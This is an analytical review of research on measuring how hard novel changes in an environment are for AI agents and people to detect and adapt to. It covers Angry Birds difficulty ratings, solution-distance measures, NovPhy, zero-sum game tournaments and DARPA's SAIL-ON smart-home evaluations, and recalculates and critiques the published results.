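Friction affects movement along a surface, so a block gives evidence about friction when it is pushed along a platform but not when it drops off a tower. The rule for bounciness is looser and counts almost any movement as evidence, because bounciness shows when objects collide. However, a block that slides gently to a stop may not collide with anything.

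### Two measures of difficulty

The third module turns these results into a rating between 0 and 1, where 1 is the hardest. Its two algorithms both assume that a player who has not yet noticed anything shoots at the target expected to give the most information.

To find the best target, the module gives each one an impact score. If only one object in the level is novel, the score is the number of objects the shot would move. If the novelty affects a whole material, the score is the number of different materials that would move. If the player already knows that wood is normal, wooden objects add nothing to the score. The score doesn't depend on which object is novel, so the imaginary player can search sensibly without knowing the answer.

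**Probabilistic interaction difficulty (PID)** measures how many of the available targets would be a waste of a shot. Before shot i, let N be the number of targets and n the number that would reveal the novelty. The share that would reveal nothing is

M_i = (N − n)/N.

If M_i is 1, no target would reveal the novelty. The algorithm then adds 1 to the total, simulates a shot at the best target, updates the level and repeats the calculation for the next bird. Once any target would reveal the novelty, the algorithm adds that M_i to the total and stops. PID is the total divided by the number of birds.

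**Best-shot interaction difficulty (BID)** considers only the best target. The algorithm counts the best shots that don't reveal the novelty, stopping at the first one that does, and divides the count by the number of birds.

For example, a level might have three birds and a novel block behind a wall. At first no target would reveal the novelty, so M₁ is 1. The first shot, at the best target, is uninformative but knocks down part of the wall. There are now four targets, and only the best one would make the novel block slide, so M₂ is 0.75 and both algorithms stop. PID is (1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.58, and BID is 1/3, or 0.33. Pinto and colleagues weight the two equally in their experiment, so the combined difficulty is 0.46. If no shot in the sequence would have revealed the novelty, both measures would be 1.

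The two measures can differ sharply. Suppose one of four targets is a lone novel pig, and the best target is the base of a large tower with no pigs in it. The PID calculation stops before the first shot and gives 0.75/3, or 0.25. But if the next two best targets are also parts of the tower, BID is 1, the same as for a novelty that nobody could detect. A player less systematic than the imaginary one might happen to shoot the pig first and notice the change at once, so BID is not a strict lower bound.

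Another weakness of PID is that its calculation stops once detection becomes possible, however unlikely detection is. Suppose two levels have three birds each. In the first, one target out of 20 would reveal the novelty from the start, so PID is 0.95/3, or 0.32. In the second, no target would reveal it on the first shot and every target would on the second, so PID is 1/3, or 0.33. By PID, the second level is slightly harder. But a player who chose targets at random would always notice the novelty there by the second shot, and would notice it in the first level only about 14% of the time, if the odds stayed at one in 20 for all three shots. PID is therefore not the probability of missing the novelty, despite its name. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge a related shortcut, which is that the algorithm saves time by following only the best shot from one state to the next and ignoring the other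 shots a player might take.

### Twenty human players

No open-world agents for Angry Birds were publicly available when the researchers designed their experiment, so they tested the ratings on people. Twenty volunteers aged 20 to 35 first played 10 normal levels to learn how objects move. They then played 15 levels that each contained a novelty, with one attempt per level, and described what they had noticed. A session took 40 to 50 minutes.

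There were three novelties, and each affected every object of its type in the level:

- weaker gravity for pigs, which made them fall more slowly
- wood with four times its normal bounciness
- stone with five times its normal life, which made it harder to destroy

For each novelty, Pinto and colleagues generated 100 levels and rated them. They labelled the lowest-rated third easy, the middle third medium and the highest-rated third hard, then picked levels at random from each class.

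Detection rates followed the predicted order for all three novelties, highest in the easy levels and lowest in the hard ones. The contrast was greatest for the slow-falling pigs, which all the players noticed in the easy levels and none noticed in the hard levels. This is good evidence that the placement of objects matters, since the change to gravity was the same and only the level differed. It is weaker evidence for the finer steps of the scale. If no shot could make a pig fall in the hard levels, the result would show that the method can identify levels where the change is impossible to notice, which is useful but doesn't require a scale.

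The researchers also counted the shots that players took to notice a novelty and divided by the number of birds in the level. They averaged this only over players who succeeded, so there is no value for slow-falling pigs in the hard levels, where no one did. For bouncy wood, the average rose from easy to hard as predicted. For the tougher stone, it was highest in the hard levels but lower in the medium levels than in the easy ones. Pinto and colleagues observed that some players never noticed a change, while others kept shooting to confirm one they had already noticed. The shot count therefore depended on players' caution as well as the difficulty of the level.

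The small number of levels makes all these results less certain. Three novelties and three classes make nine combinations. If everyone played the same 15 levels, as the description suggests, at least three combinations had only one level, and a peculiarity of that level could have decided the result. The players also met the same novelties repeatedly, so someone who had discovered bouncy wood in one level would probably look for it in the next.

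Every test level contained a novelty, so the study could not measure how often players would report a change in a normal level. The descriptions helped exclude lucky guesses, but cautious and suspicious players could still have had very different detection rates on the same level.

The difficulty classes were also relative to each novelty. A "hard" level with bouncy wood was hard compared with other bouncy-wood levels, and could have had a lower rating than a "medium" level with slow-falling pigs. The study therefore tested whether the method can rank levels that contain the same novelty, but not whether it can rank one kind of novelty against another. It also did not include a change in friction, for which the method gives its clearest rule.

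### Perfect detection and the size of the change

The ratings assume an ideal player who notices every change in movement, however slight, so they ignore the size of a change. Wood that is 10% bouncier than normal gets the same rating as wood that is four times as bouncy. The human study tested only one size of each novelty, so it could not show how much size matters. In the lunar lander experiments, the best detector did much worse on smaller changes to the craft's dynamics. An agent that predicts movement with a learned model makes some errors even on normal objects, and a small change can be hard to distinguish from those errors.

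The players who overlooked the tougher stone contradict the assumption. This doesn't make the rating wrong as a lower bound, because it wasn't meant to predict whether a particular player would fail. But it limits what an evaluator can conclude from a low rating, because an agent playing a level rated 0.1 can see the evidence early and may still fail to recognise it.

A high rating is not conclusive either, because the physics is approximate. The rules don't predict where a falling object will land or what it will hit there, and Pinto and colleagues say the nine cases may not cover every situation. If a falling block rolled into the novel object and pushed it along the ground, a player could notice a change in a level that the method rates as impossible.

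The calculation also requires full knowledge of the novelty, including which objects have changed and which property. A test designer knows this, but an agent in an open world and its operators don't. The method can therefore help select levels for a test, but it can't estimate how likely an agent is to notice a change that nobody has thought of. Using it in another environment would require new rules for how objects move and new threshold values.

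### Artificial agents and later work

In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022) tested two artificial agents on 18 novelties in Angry Birds. Each agent completed 50 trials per novelty, and each trial had 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 novel ones. The researchers did not rate the novelties with PID or BID.

One agent detected one novelty in every trial, after an average of 4.3 levels, but detected a second novelty in only 54% of trials, after an average of 52.9 levels. It detected a third novelty in 60% of trials, after an average of 44.3 levels, while another agent never detected it. Because the first agent could detect the third novelty, a lack of evidence in the levels can't be the only reason the other agent failed.

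Ratings for an ideal player could also have helped explain the first agent's delay. If only one level in five gave the ideal player any chance to notice the third novelty, that player would need five levels on average, and most of the agent's 44 would be due to its own uninformative shots or slow detector. If only one level in 40 revealed the change, a delay of 44 levels would be close to the best possible. PID and BID would need to be extended to make this comparison, because they rate a single level and these agents gathered evidence over many.

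No published study appears to use PID or BID to predict how well artificial agents detect novelty. Pinto and colleagues proposed using them in a program that generates Angry Birds levels with a chosen detection difficulty, and in PHYRE, a collection of physical puzzles. Nagoda Gamage's *Content Generation for Open-World Physics-Based Environments* pursues a similar aim by generating tasks whose novelties agents can both detect and adapt to. The closest successor is *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection and Adaptation in Physical Environments* (Pinto, Gamage and colleagues, 2024), which applies a wider set of measures to Angry Birds. These measures account for the appearance and location of objects and the actions an agent has to take, and they combine spatial reasoning with learning algorithms and statistical distances.

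Other work on the game puts less emphasis on detection. *NovPhy* (2023), which presents a set of Angry Birds tasks for testing physical reasoning, considers detection trivial in its setting because the novelty obviously changes how an agent has to solve the task. It prioritizes adaptation. *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (2022) estimates how hard it is to adapt by comparing the solutions available before and after a change.

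## How hard a novelty is to cope with: comparing solutions before and after a change

A player who has noticed that pigs now fall slowly still has to find a shot that kills them. PID and BID don't cover this problem. Nikonova, Xue and colleagues address it in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* by comparing solutions before and after the change. A novelty should be easy to cope with if many shots still clear the level, and hard if few do. They consider their measure more practical than Boult and colleagues' framework because it doesn't need an optimal agent, which can be hard to obtain.

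### The distance between two sets of solutions

A solution is a sequence of actions that ends in success, such as two shots that together destroy every pig. P_A is the set of solutions in the normal world and P_B the set in the changed world. The first equation compares an old solution with a new one that has the same number of actions, n:

d = Σ ‖a_i^A − a_i^B‖ / (n · max_a).

The sum runs over the actions, and max_a is the largest possible difference between two actions, so d lies between 0 and 1. If an action is a launch angle from 0° to 90°, shots at 10° and 19° are 0.1 apart.

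The second equation compares all the solutions of length n:

D_n = [(|P_A,n| − |P_B,n|) + Σ d] / max(|P_A|, |P_B|).

The bars count solutions. The sum of d matches old solutions with their nearest new ones, and it has as many terms as the smaller set has members. The third equation combines the lengths:

D = Σ D_n / max(|P_A|, |P_B|).

Because of the difference in counts, losing solutions raises the difficulty. Each lost solution adds 1 to the numerator of the second equation, while a solution that moves slightly adds much less. An agent that has to search for a new solution is less likely to find one when few are left. If the change creates more solutions than it destroys, D can be negative, which an ordinary distance can't be. Nikonova and colleagues took inspiration from the Hausdorff distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets are, but it ignores the sizes of the sets.

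As printed, the equations divide by the larger number of solutions twice, in the second equation and in the third. The invented levels below have one bird each, so every solution is a single launch angle.

| Solutions before | Solutions after | D, dividing once | D, dividing twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°, 30°, 50°, 70° | 19°, 39° | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 19°, 39° | 10°, 30°, 50°, 70° | −0.45 | −0.11 |
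| 10°, 30° | 19°, 39° | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the level loses two solutions, which adds 2. The shots at 10° and 30° are each 9° from the nearest new solution, which adds 0.1 twice. The total of 2.2, divided by 4, is 0.55, and a second division by 4 gives 0.14. (The equation doesn't specify which two of the four old solutions to match. The shots at 50° and 70° would give 0.62 after one division.)

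The researchers probably divided only once. For single-shot levels, a second division would limit D to 1 divided by the larger number of solutions, so a level with two solutions could not score above 0.5. One novelty they tested has an average distance of 0.76, so more than half of its levels would need to have only one known solution.

The third row shows a weakness of the measure. Both old shots might now miss, so an agent that repeated them would fail every time, but the distance is only 0.10 because the number of solutions is the same. The measure therefore suits an agent that searches for new solutions better than one that repeats old ones. The distance can also be zero when the task has become harder. Suppose ten one-shot solutions disappear and ten two-shot solutions replace them. The first group contributes 10/10 and the second −10/10, so the distance is zero, although every level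 now takes twice as many accurate shots.

### Twelve novelties and a claim of high accuracy

A real level has too many solutions to list, so Nikonova and colleagues sampled them. They added each of 12 novelties to 100 levels of the Angry Birds clone and had 50 randomly initialised agents explore the levels with and without the novelty for 100 episodes. They used the successful sequences in place of the full sets of solutions. They classed a novelty as easy if its average distance was 0 or less, medium if it was above 0 and up to 0.3, and hard if it was above 0.3.

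They then ran agents designed to cope with novelty on more than 1,000 levels per novelty. These agents passed 39.5% of levels with easy novelties, 38.7% with medium ones and 22.1% with hard ones. The order is as predicted, but the pass rates for easy and medium novelties differ by less than one percentage point. The table below, sorted by distance, gives the change in the agents' average pass rate for each novelty.

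| Novelty | Distance | Predicted difficulty | Change in pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | Hard | −35 |
| 2 | 0.46 | Hard | −13 |
| 10 | 0.43 | Hard | −10 |
| 6 | 0.29 | Medium | −9 |
| 9 | 0.28 | Medium | −17 |
| 5 | 0.26 | Medium | −7 |
| 11 | 0.23 | Medium | −2 |
| 7 | 0.22 | Medium | −19 |
| 12 | −0.03 | Easy | −7 |
| 8 | −0.10 | Easy | −13 |
| 3 | −0.15 | Easy | +20 |
| 4 | −0.16 | Easy | −5 |

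Nikonova and colleagues conclude that their method predicted difficulty with high accuracy. They give no correlation coefficient, so the ones here are calculated for this report from the data in the table. The correlation between distance and change in pass rate is about −0.70 over all 12 novelties, where −1 would be a perfect fit. Without novelties 1 and 3, it is about −0.26, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With ten data points, it would have to be stronger than about −0.63.

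Leaving out the two most extreme results would weaken almost any correlation, so −0.26 is not a better estimate of the true relationship. But it does show that most of the fit comes from those two novelties. One of them, novelty 3, is also evidence against the measure's precision, because it has almost the same distance as novelty 4, yet agents did much better than usual with novelty 3 and slightly worse than usual with novelty 4.

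The predicted difficulty classes fit the results no better. The researchers think the classes of novelties 8 and 11 should be swapped, and they attribute these two errors to the randomness of the sampling agents or the small number of levels. But novelties 7 and 9, both rated medium, also reduced the agents' performance more than novelties 2 and 10, both rated hard. If the three largest losses count as hard, the next five as medium and the rest as easy, at most six of the 12 predictions are correct, and guessing would get about four right on average. The results are good evidence that the measure identified one very damaging novelty, but not that it can rank ordinary ones.

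Nikonova and colleagues suggest taking more samples or exploring in a more sophisticated way. More sampling might help, but random play has a bias that larger samples remove only slowly. If a level needs three accurate shots and each random shot has a one in 20 chance of being right, random play succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts. A sample could easily contain no solution either before or after the change, even if a skilled player would find the first version easy and the second impossible.

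### People and agents in NovPhy

Several of the same researchers then tested adaptation directly in *NovPhy*. They applied one novelty from each of the eight types in DARPA's hierarchy to five physical scenarios, in which the player has to apply a single force or several forces to a target, or make an object roll, fall or slide to it. They designed each of the 40 combinations so that every solution has to deal with the novelty. For instance, when gravity is inverted, the player has to make an object roll up a ramp.

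Forty-seven people, none of them experienced players, each played ten combinations with four changed levels in each. Eleven artificial agents played 40 trials of every combination, with 40 changed levels per trial. The table shows the share of levels passed in the second half of the changed levels, which is the last two for people and the last 20 for agents. DQN is a reinforcement learning agent, shown first with a frozen policy and then with NAPPING, an added component for adapting to novelty. Datalab follows hand-written strategies.

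| Novelty | People | DQN, frozen | DQN with NAPPING | Datalab | Random shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slingshot on the right instead of the left | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pigs or blocks of a new colour | 95% | 65% | 79% | 37% | 1% |
| Inverted gravity | 92% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| A fan that blows objects to the right | 85% | 6% | 73% | 5% | 1% |
| A stronger upward air current | 78% | 7% | 56% | 3% | 1% |
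| An air current that pushes down instead of up | 78% | 7% | 45% | 8% | 2% |
| A storm after the first bird dies | 76% | 27% | 21% | 13% | 2% |
| Round wooden objects that act as magnets | 69% | 10% | 75% | 10% | 6% |

People found the moved slingshot the easiest novelty, but no agent passed a level with it in this part of the trials. The agents choose a target, and a trajectory planner supplied by the researchers works out where to release the bird to hit it. The agents failed because the planner assumes normal gravity and a slingshot on the left, and none of them could correct it. People did not have this limitation, and they did worst when a shot had to be very accurate, as with the magnets.

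The rank correlation between the first and third columns of figures is about −0.28 (again calculated here, not in the paper), so ranking the novelties by people's results would not have predicted which ones this agent could handle. People and the agent also did well in different scenarios. People passed 87% of levels that required several forces, almost their best result, while DQN with NAPPING passed 11%, its worst. Its best was 59%, in the rolling scenario.

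The agent that shot at random passed 3% of the inverted-gravity levels, more than any other artificial agent, presumably because it didn't use the planner. Since random play could find some solutions, a measure of solution distance based on it might rate this novelty as fairly mild, even though the novelty defeats every agent that aims. This is a conjecture, because the researchers did not calculate solution distances for these levels.

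Comparisons between people and agents mostly give the agents an advantage. The researchers told the learning agents when the novelty began and gave them ten times as many changed levels as people. With the magnets, DQN with NAPPING eventually did better than people, but after four attempts it was still doing worse than them.

People also detected the novelty without a false alarm in 96% of trials, after an average of 1.07 changed levels. Datalab, which monitored its own pass rate for changes, did so in 45% of trials. People were least likely to notice a stronger air current when a level required only a single force. In that case they had to adjust their aim only slightly, and noticing the change made no difference to how well they adapted.

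*NovPhy* is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what machines can do, because none of its agents was a language model. A journal version followed in 2024, and its abstract, reprinted in 2025, repeats the conclusion that people are far ahead. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested the general physical reasoning of models that process both images and text, using six interactive physics environments, and found significant gaps in even the best models. It did not test adaptation to a change of rules, and newer models have appeared since.

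### Changed rules in zero-sum games

A measure can also show how a novelty's difficulty depends on the players. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) changed the rules of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and measured which fixed strategies gained and which lost.

Their first game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, both earn 6 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the other earns 0. Thirty strategies played one another in 100-round matches, under the standard payoffs and under 20 altered sets. The strategies included one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move.

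The second game was two-player Texas hold'em poker, with ten strategies and 1,000 hands per pairing. The five novelties made players exchange hands before the showdown, shuffled the ranking of hands, shuffled the values of cards, removed all cards below 10, and restricted the bets players could make.

For each pair of strategies, i and m, the researchers recorded A(i, m), the share of the games or the money that i won against m. The two players' shares always add up to 1. The robustness score of strategy i under novelty j is its average share against the n − 1 other strategies:

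r_i(j) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_j(i, m).

A strategy counts as robust if its scores under different novelties are close together and close to its original score. The global impact of a novelty is the average absolute change over all ordered pairs:

impact(j) = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ |A_j(i, m) − A_0(i, m)|,

where A_0 is the share under the normal rules. If one strategy's share against another falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the other's rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the impact is 0.3. Without the absolute value, the two changes would cancel out. This happens for every pair, so on this scale no novelty can make the game harder for the players as a whole. Global impact therefore measures how much a novelty reshuffles the players, and a high value means that some of them have benefited.

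### Which strategies gained and lost

Multiplying every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by 100 changed nothing, as expected. Seven of the 20 novelties had a high impact. In one, a player who cooperates with a defector earns 15,200, while the defector earns 1,110. Cooperative strategies did much better than under the normal rules, and those that defect did worse.

Cooperation, which Kejriwal and colleagues describe as the dominant strategy under these payoffs, is dominant only in terms of a player's result relative to the opponent's. Against an opponent who cooperates, a player earns 1,110 by defecting and only 6 by cooperating. Under another novelty, both players earn 20,000 if their choices differ and 60 if they match. Since the two always earn the same amount, every match is a tie and every strategy gets a relative score of 0.5, even though one pair of players might earn over 300 times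 as much as another.

The strategies that always cooperate or always defect had the widest range of scores, from about 0.35 to 0.65 across the novelties. The scores of tit for tat and its variants changed very little. For 28 of the 30 strategies, the average score differed significantly from its original value. The exceptions were Appeaser and an adaptive form of tit for tat, which both adjust to the opponent's moves. A strategy that reacts to its opponent tends to get a similar result to its opponent's, which may explain why new payoffs had little effect on tit for tat's share.

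The poker novelties had less impact. Exchanging hands changed players' shares by about 0.09 on average, restricting players to going all-in or folding changed them by about 0.07, and the other three novelties had smaller effects. Strategies that always call or always raise were the most sensitive. The player that acted at random had the highest average robustness score, which Kejriwal and colleagues attribute to it having no fixed pattern for a new rule to disrupt. Holder and colleagues describe similar cases in DARPA's programme, where some agents that couldn't adapt still coped with a novelty because their approach didn't depend on the details that had changed.

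However, the score averages a player's results after a change, so a player can also score well because it was already strong before the change. Under the normal rules, one of the more elaborate poker strategies ended with only 24% of the money against the random player, so the random player's high average may partly reflect how well it did before the change.

Because the strategies are fixed, these experiments measure the immediate effect of a change, not how quickly a player could recover. Kejriwal and colleagues call their method descriptive, since they have to run the tournaments to find out how disruptive a novelty is. The solution distance, by contrast, is an attempt to predict this from random play, before any of the agents of interest has encountered the novelty.

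### One ranking for all players

Players may agree on which changes are easiest and hardest to cope with. A change that preserves every incentive, such as the multiplied payoffs, harms none of them, and a change that removes every solution defeats them all. How a player ranks the changes in between depends on the assumptions it relies on. For example, a strategy of constant defection relies on the reward for exploiting a cooperator, while an agent with a trajectory planner relies on gravity.

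It is more plausible that agents share an order of difficulty when a designer increases the same kind of demand. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of sequential decision tasks, has four difficulty levels that differ in features such as grid size and the number of obstacles. Averaged over 37 tasks, all four agents compared did worse at each successive level, although the drop from easiest to hardest ranged from 53% to 83%. The levels are not novelties in the sense of breaking an assumption, but the results suggest that agents might agree on whether a strong fan is harder than a weak one, though not on whether a fan is harder than a magnet.

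Some researchers grade a novelty by how much it hurts the performance of one reference player. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) graded changes to the shooting game ViZDoom by the win rate of a single agent that won 99.1% of normal games. Six novelties cut its win rate to between 0% and 52.6%, and all six received the top grade. *When Successful Strategies Fail* graded novelties by the share of normal performance that a deliberately weak language model lost. Such grades are easy to interpret, but they apply to other players only as far as those players share the reference player's assumptions.

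Differences among agents also affect the test of the solution distance, because its pass rates are averages over several agents. If one agent handled a novelty well and another failed, the average might match neither agent's result. Even a perfect count of the remaining solutions could then correlate weakly with the pass rates. Separate pass rates for each agent would help show whether the weak correlation came from the measure or from differences among the agents.

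## Testing agents on novelties hidden from their designers

Researchers who choose the novelties for their own agent may build in the knowledge the test requires, even unintentionally. DARPA criticised this practice in *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), its call for proposals for a programme that ran from 2019 to 2023. SAIL-ON paid some teams to build agents and others to invent novelties for them. The military is interested because troops face surprise actions by an adversary, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain, and AI systems adapt poorly to such conditions, according to the programme's web page, DARPA's *SAIL-ON*.

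According to Holder and colleagues, ten teams built agents and six evaluated them, with a firewall between the two groups. The evaluation teams built novelty generators, programs that produce altered versions of an environment. The generators covered Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and ViZDoom, as well as image and human activity recognition. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in the programme's hierarchy, in three of these environments and a separate military simulation. This made it harder for a team to tailor its agent to one game.

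The agent teams still knew a good deal about what to expect, because they had helped write the hierarchy and knew that changes would be sudden and lasting. The firewall hid the particular novelties and their timing. A team might expect a change to the dice in Monopoly but not know that the game would use four of them. The number could vary from game to game, according to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. The programme also expected teams not to exploit clues in the software, such as an unfamiliar variable name, that would reveal a novelty without requiring any understanding of the game.

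### Scoring a trial

A SAIL-ON trial is a sequence of instances, such as games, levels or days. The first instances are normal, then novelty begins at a point unknown to the agent and continues until the end of the trial. A baseline agent goes through the same sequence. The evaluators run many trials, with novelty starting at different points. Under the protocol Pinto and colleagues proposed, they reset the agent after each trial so that it can't carry over what it has learned.

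Three metrics measure detection. CDT (correctly detected trials) is the share of trials in which the first alarm comes after the novelty begins. FN-CDT is the average detection delay in those trials, measured in instances. FP is the false positive rate, counted by trials.

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because Pinto and colleagues' Angry Birds trials had far more novel levels than normal ones. An agent that raised an alarm on the first level and never withdrew it would classify about 87% of the levels correctly without detecting anything. One real agent was 93% accurate on a novelty, even though it raised the alarm too early in 16% of trials. Another was only 14% accurate on a novelty that it detected correctly in 54% of trials.

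Two ratios measure adaptation. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) divides the agent's score after the novelty by the baseline's score before it:

NRP = P(agent, after) / P(baseline, before).

Performance task improvement (PTI) is the agent's share of the two scores after the novelty:

PTI = P(agent, after) / [P(agent, after) + P(baseline, after)].

Suppose the baseline's score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when novelty begins, while the agent reaches 0.6. NRP is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so the agent reaches three quarters of the baseline's normal level. PTI is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67, so the agent scores twice as much as the baseline. The evaluators calculate both ratios over all novel instances and over the first 10% of them. They also calculate PTI over the last 10%, to measure how well the agent does after it has had time to learn.

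NRP depends heavily on the novelty itself. A change that makes the task easier can raise it above 1 without any adaptation, and a very damaging change can keep it low however well the agent responds. On one Angry Birds novelty, an agent scored far less than the baseline had scored on normal levels, but by the end of the trials it had almost three times the baseline's score on the changed ones. (Pinto and colleagues used an earlier version of NRP, with the sum of the two scores as the denominator. It would give 0.43 in the example above instead of 0.75, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.)

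PTI can't distinguish between agents when the baseline's score falls to zero, because any agent that scores above zero gets a PTI of 1. Neither PTI nor NRP accounts for the agent's own earlier score. For example, an agent that scores 0.9 throughout a trial, against a baseline that scores 0.8 throughout, has an NRP of 1.13 and a PTI of 0.53, although nothing required it to adapt.

### Eight changes in a smart home

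Holder, Eaves and colleagues applied this protocol to a smart home in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*. Sensors record motion, light, temperature and the opening of doors and cabinets, and the agent uses these readings to classify what the inhabitant is doing as one of 11 activities, such as sleeping, cooking or taking medicine. The agent can't affect the home, so it can't experiment to find out what has changed, whereas an Angry Birds player can do so with a well-chosen shot.

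Each trial covers 200 days, and novelty begins on a random day between days 30 and 50. The data come from four real homes, supplemented by data from a generator trained on real recordings. After each prediction, the agent receives its accuracy so far that day. It receives correct answers only after it has raised an alarm, and then for only half of its predictions. The baseline is a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It bases each prediction on the last 30 sensor readings and never retrains.

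The researchers created three levels of difficulty for each type of novelty.

| Type | Change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Additional sensors start working | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Agents | The inhabitant's routine jumps ahead in time | 30–60 days | 120–150 days | 260–300 days |
| Actions | Another person's data replace some or all of the inhabitant's | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Relations | The sensors in one room stop working | Study | Living room | Bedroom |
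| Interactions | Visitors are in the home | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Environment | A temperature change triggers motion sensors at random | 5% chance | 10% chance | 15% chance |
| Goals | The inhabitant pretends to leave home | 6 times a day | 12 times a day | 18 times a day |
| Events | Daily activities speed up | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |

For the last type, the paper's text gives speeds of about 1.1, 2 and 10 times instead. Several of the changes imitate real ones. For instance, some elderly inhabitants pretended to go out more often to satisfy a caregiver who wanted them to take walks.

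The levels describe how hard it is to adapt to a novelty. The bedroom is the hard case among the rooms because the inhabitant uses it most, so the classifier loses the most useful information. Holder, Eaves and colleagues expected harder novelties to be easier to detect because they change the agent's performance more.

OTACON's designers learned what the novelties were only after the evaluation. They had tuned the agent on mock novelties of their own and also prepared it for new kinds of activity, which did not appear in the test.

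### How OTACON detects a change and adapts

OTACON runs alongside an ordinary classifier, in this case another random forest, and decides when to retrain it. The process has four steps.

1. **Model the normal home.** OTACON arranges the training data in a table, with a row for each record and a column for each feature, such as the time of day or the last sensor triggered. A Bayesian method called probabilistic cross-categorisation sorts the columns into groups of related features. Within each group of columns, it then sorts the rows into categories of similar records. The method doesn't fix the number of groups or categories beforehand, and it allows for records from categories it has never seen.

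2. **Calculate the surprisal of each new record.** If Â is the model of the normal home, the surprisal of a record x is

 s = −log p(x | Â).

With natural logarithms, a record with probability 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.3, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. Because the model covers combinations of features, it can assign a high surprisal to motion in the kitchen at 3 a.m. even if kitchen motion and night-time motion are both common. OTACON also monitors the classifier's predictions and accuracy.

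3. **Look for a change point.** A second algorithm monitors the stream of surprisals and calculates the probability that their distribution has changed. If this probability exceeds a threshold, OTACON raises an alarm. The algorithm also estimates the run length, the number of days since the last change. Suppose the average daily surprisal stays near 2.2 for weeks and then rises to 3.9, 4.2 and 4.0. One high day could be an anomaly, but after three of them the most likely run length may be three days, which dates the start of the novelty.

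4. **Retrain the classifier.** OTACON discards the records it collected before the estimated start and retrains the classifier each time a set number of new examples arrives. It does this only if accuracy has fallen, so that it doesn't disrupt a classifier that still works.

OTACON's published algorithm retrains on new data alone, but Holder, Eaves and colleagues report that complete retraining on new data gave poor results in early versions. They credit much of OTACON's success to a queue in which new examples gradually replace old ones, so the classifier stays usable while it learns.

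Surprisal can miss some novelties. Suppose a simplified model considers only the location of each reading and gives the kitchen and the bedroom a probability of 0.5 each. Every reading then has a surprisal of 0.69, and that would not change if the inhabitant stopped using the kitchen and every reading came from the bedroom. OTACON's model uses many more features, which makes such an exact coincidence unlikely, and a fall in the classifier's accuracy could also reveal the change.

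### Damage and detection

Holder, Eaves and colleagues ran 90 trials for each type of novelty, 30 at each level. The table averages over the levels and orders the types by how much they initially reduced the baseline's accuracy.

| Type of novelty | Baseline's initial loss | Correctly detected trials | Delay (days) | Trials with a false alarm | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions (visitors) | 40% | 91% | 0.9 | 9% | 0.915 | 0.602 |
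| Actions (another person) | 27% | 90% | 6.5 | 2% | 1.177 | 0.590 |
| Agents (later routine) | 22% | 94% | 13.5 | 3% | 0.938 | 0.534 |
| Goals (pretended departures) | 11% | 87% | 18.7 | 0% | 1.108 | 0.539 |
| Events (faster days) | 2% | 22% | 48.2 | 0% | 1.058 | 0.515 |
| Environment (random motion readings) | 1% | 57% | 36.5 | 11% | 1.158 | 0.525 |
| Relations (failed sensors) | None | 17% | 95.2 | 1% | 1.045 | 0.507 |
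| Objects (additional sensors) | None | 17% | 103.0 | 0% | 1.037 | 0.506 |

The paper doesn't report the baseline's loss, but it can be calculated from the two ratios for the first 20 days of novelty. Multiplying NRP by (1 − PTI)/PTI gives the baseline's later score divided by its earlier one. For visitors, this is 0.809 × 0.424/0.576, or about 0.60, a loss of about 40%. The figures are approximate because the published ratios are averages over many trials.

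The table supports the expectation that damaging novelties are easier to detect. OTACON detected the four most damaging types in 87% to 94% of trials, taking longer when the damage was smaller. It detected the two harmless types in only 17% of trials, and took more than three months to do so. A large change in the data affects both the surprisals and the classifier's accuracy, which gives OTACON two kinds of evidence. A failed sensor in a room that the classifier barely relies on has little effect on either.

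This relationship depends partly on the detector. Holder, Eaves and colleagues also tested IncKS, a statistical test that detects changes in individual features without using accuracy. In every trial without an earlier false alarm, it detected the change, taking an average of 9.3 days for additional sensors and 6.2 days for failed ones. But it raised an earlier false alarm in 78% of the trials with additional sensors and 63% of those with failed sensors, so some of its detections were probably coincidences.

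IncKS detected the random motion readings in 90% of trials, compared with OTACON's 57%, and had slightly fewer false alarms. The researchers think this novelty was difficult for OTACON because it affected all the motion sensors, whereas a change in behaviour tends to affect only some. IncKS may have had an advantage because the researchers had set it to raise an alarm when 60% of the features changed. They had adjusted its settings to get reasonable results in these tests, an opportunity that OTACON's designers didn't have. Another method, which monitors the classifier's errors, raised false alarms in at least 76% of trials for every type of novelty, even after similar tuning.

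OTACON's false alarms varied by home. It raised about 24 in 720 trials, 20 of them in two of the four homes. The type of novelty can't have caused them, because a false alarm comes before the novelty. A false alarm rate measured in one home may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another.

### Falling further but recovering sooner

Holder, Eaves and colleagues report that, within a type of novelty, accuracy typically fell further at harder levels. In their example, accuracy fell more with 18 pretended departures a day than with 6, but it also recovered sooner, probably because the classifier had three times as many examples to learn from each day. Ranking the three levels by initial damage would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by recovery time. Langley had predicted a similar pattern for changes that affect the whole environment.

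The researchers don't report detection rates for each level, so the evidence that harder novelties are easier to detect comes from comparing different types of novelty, not different amounts of the same change.

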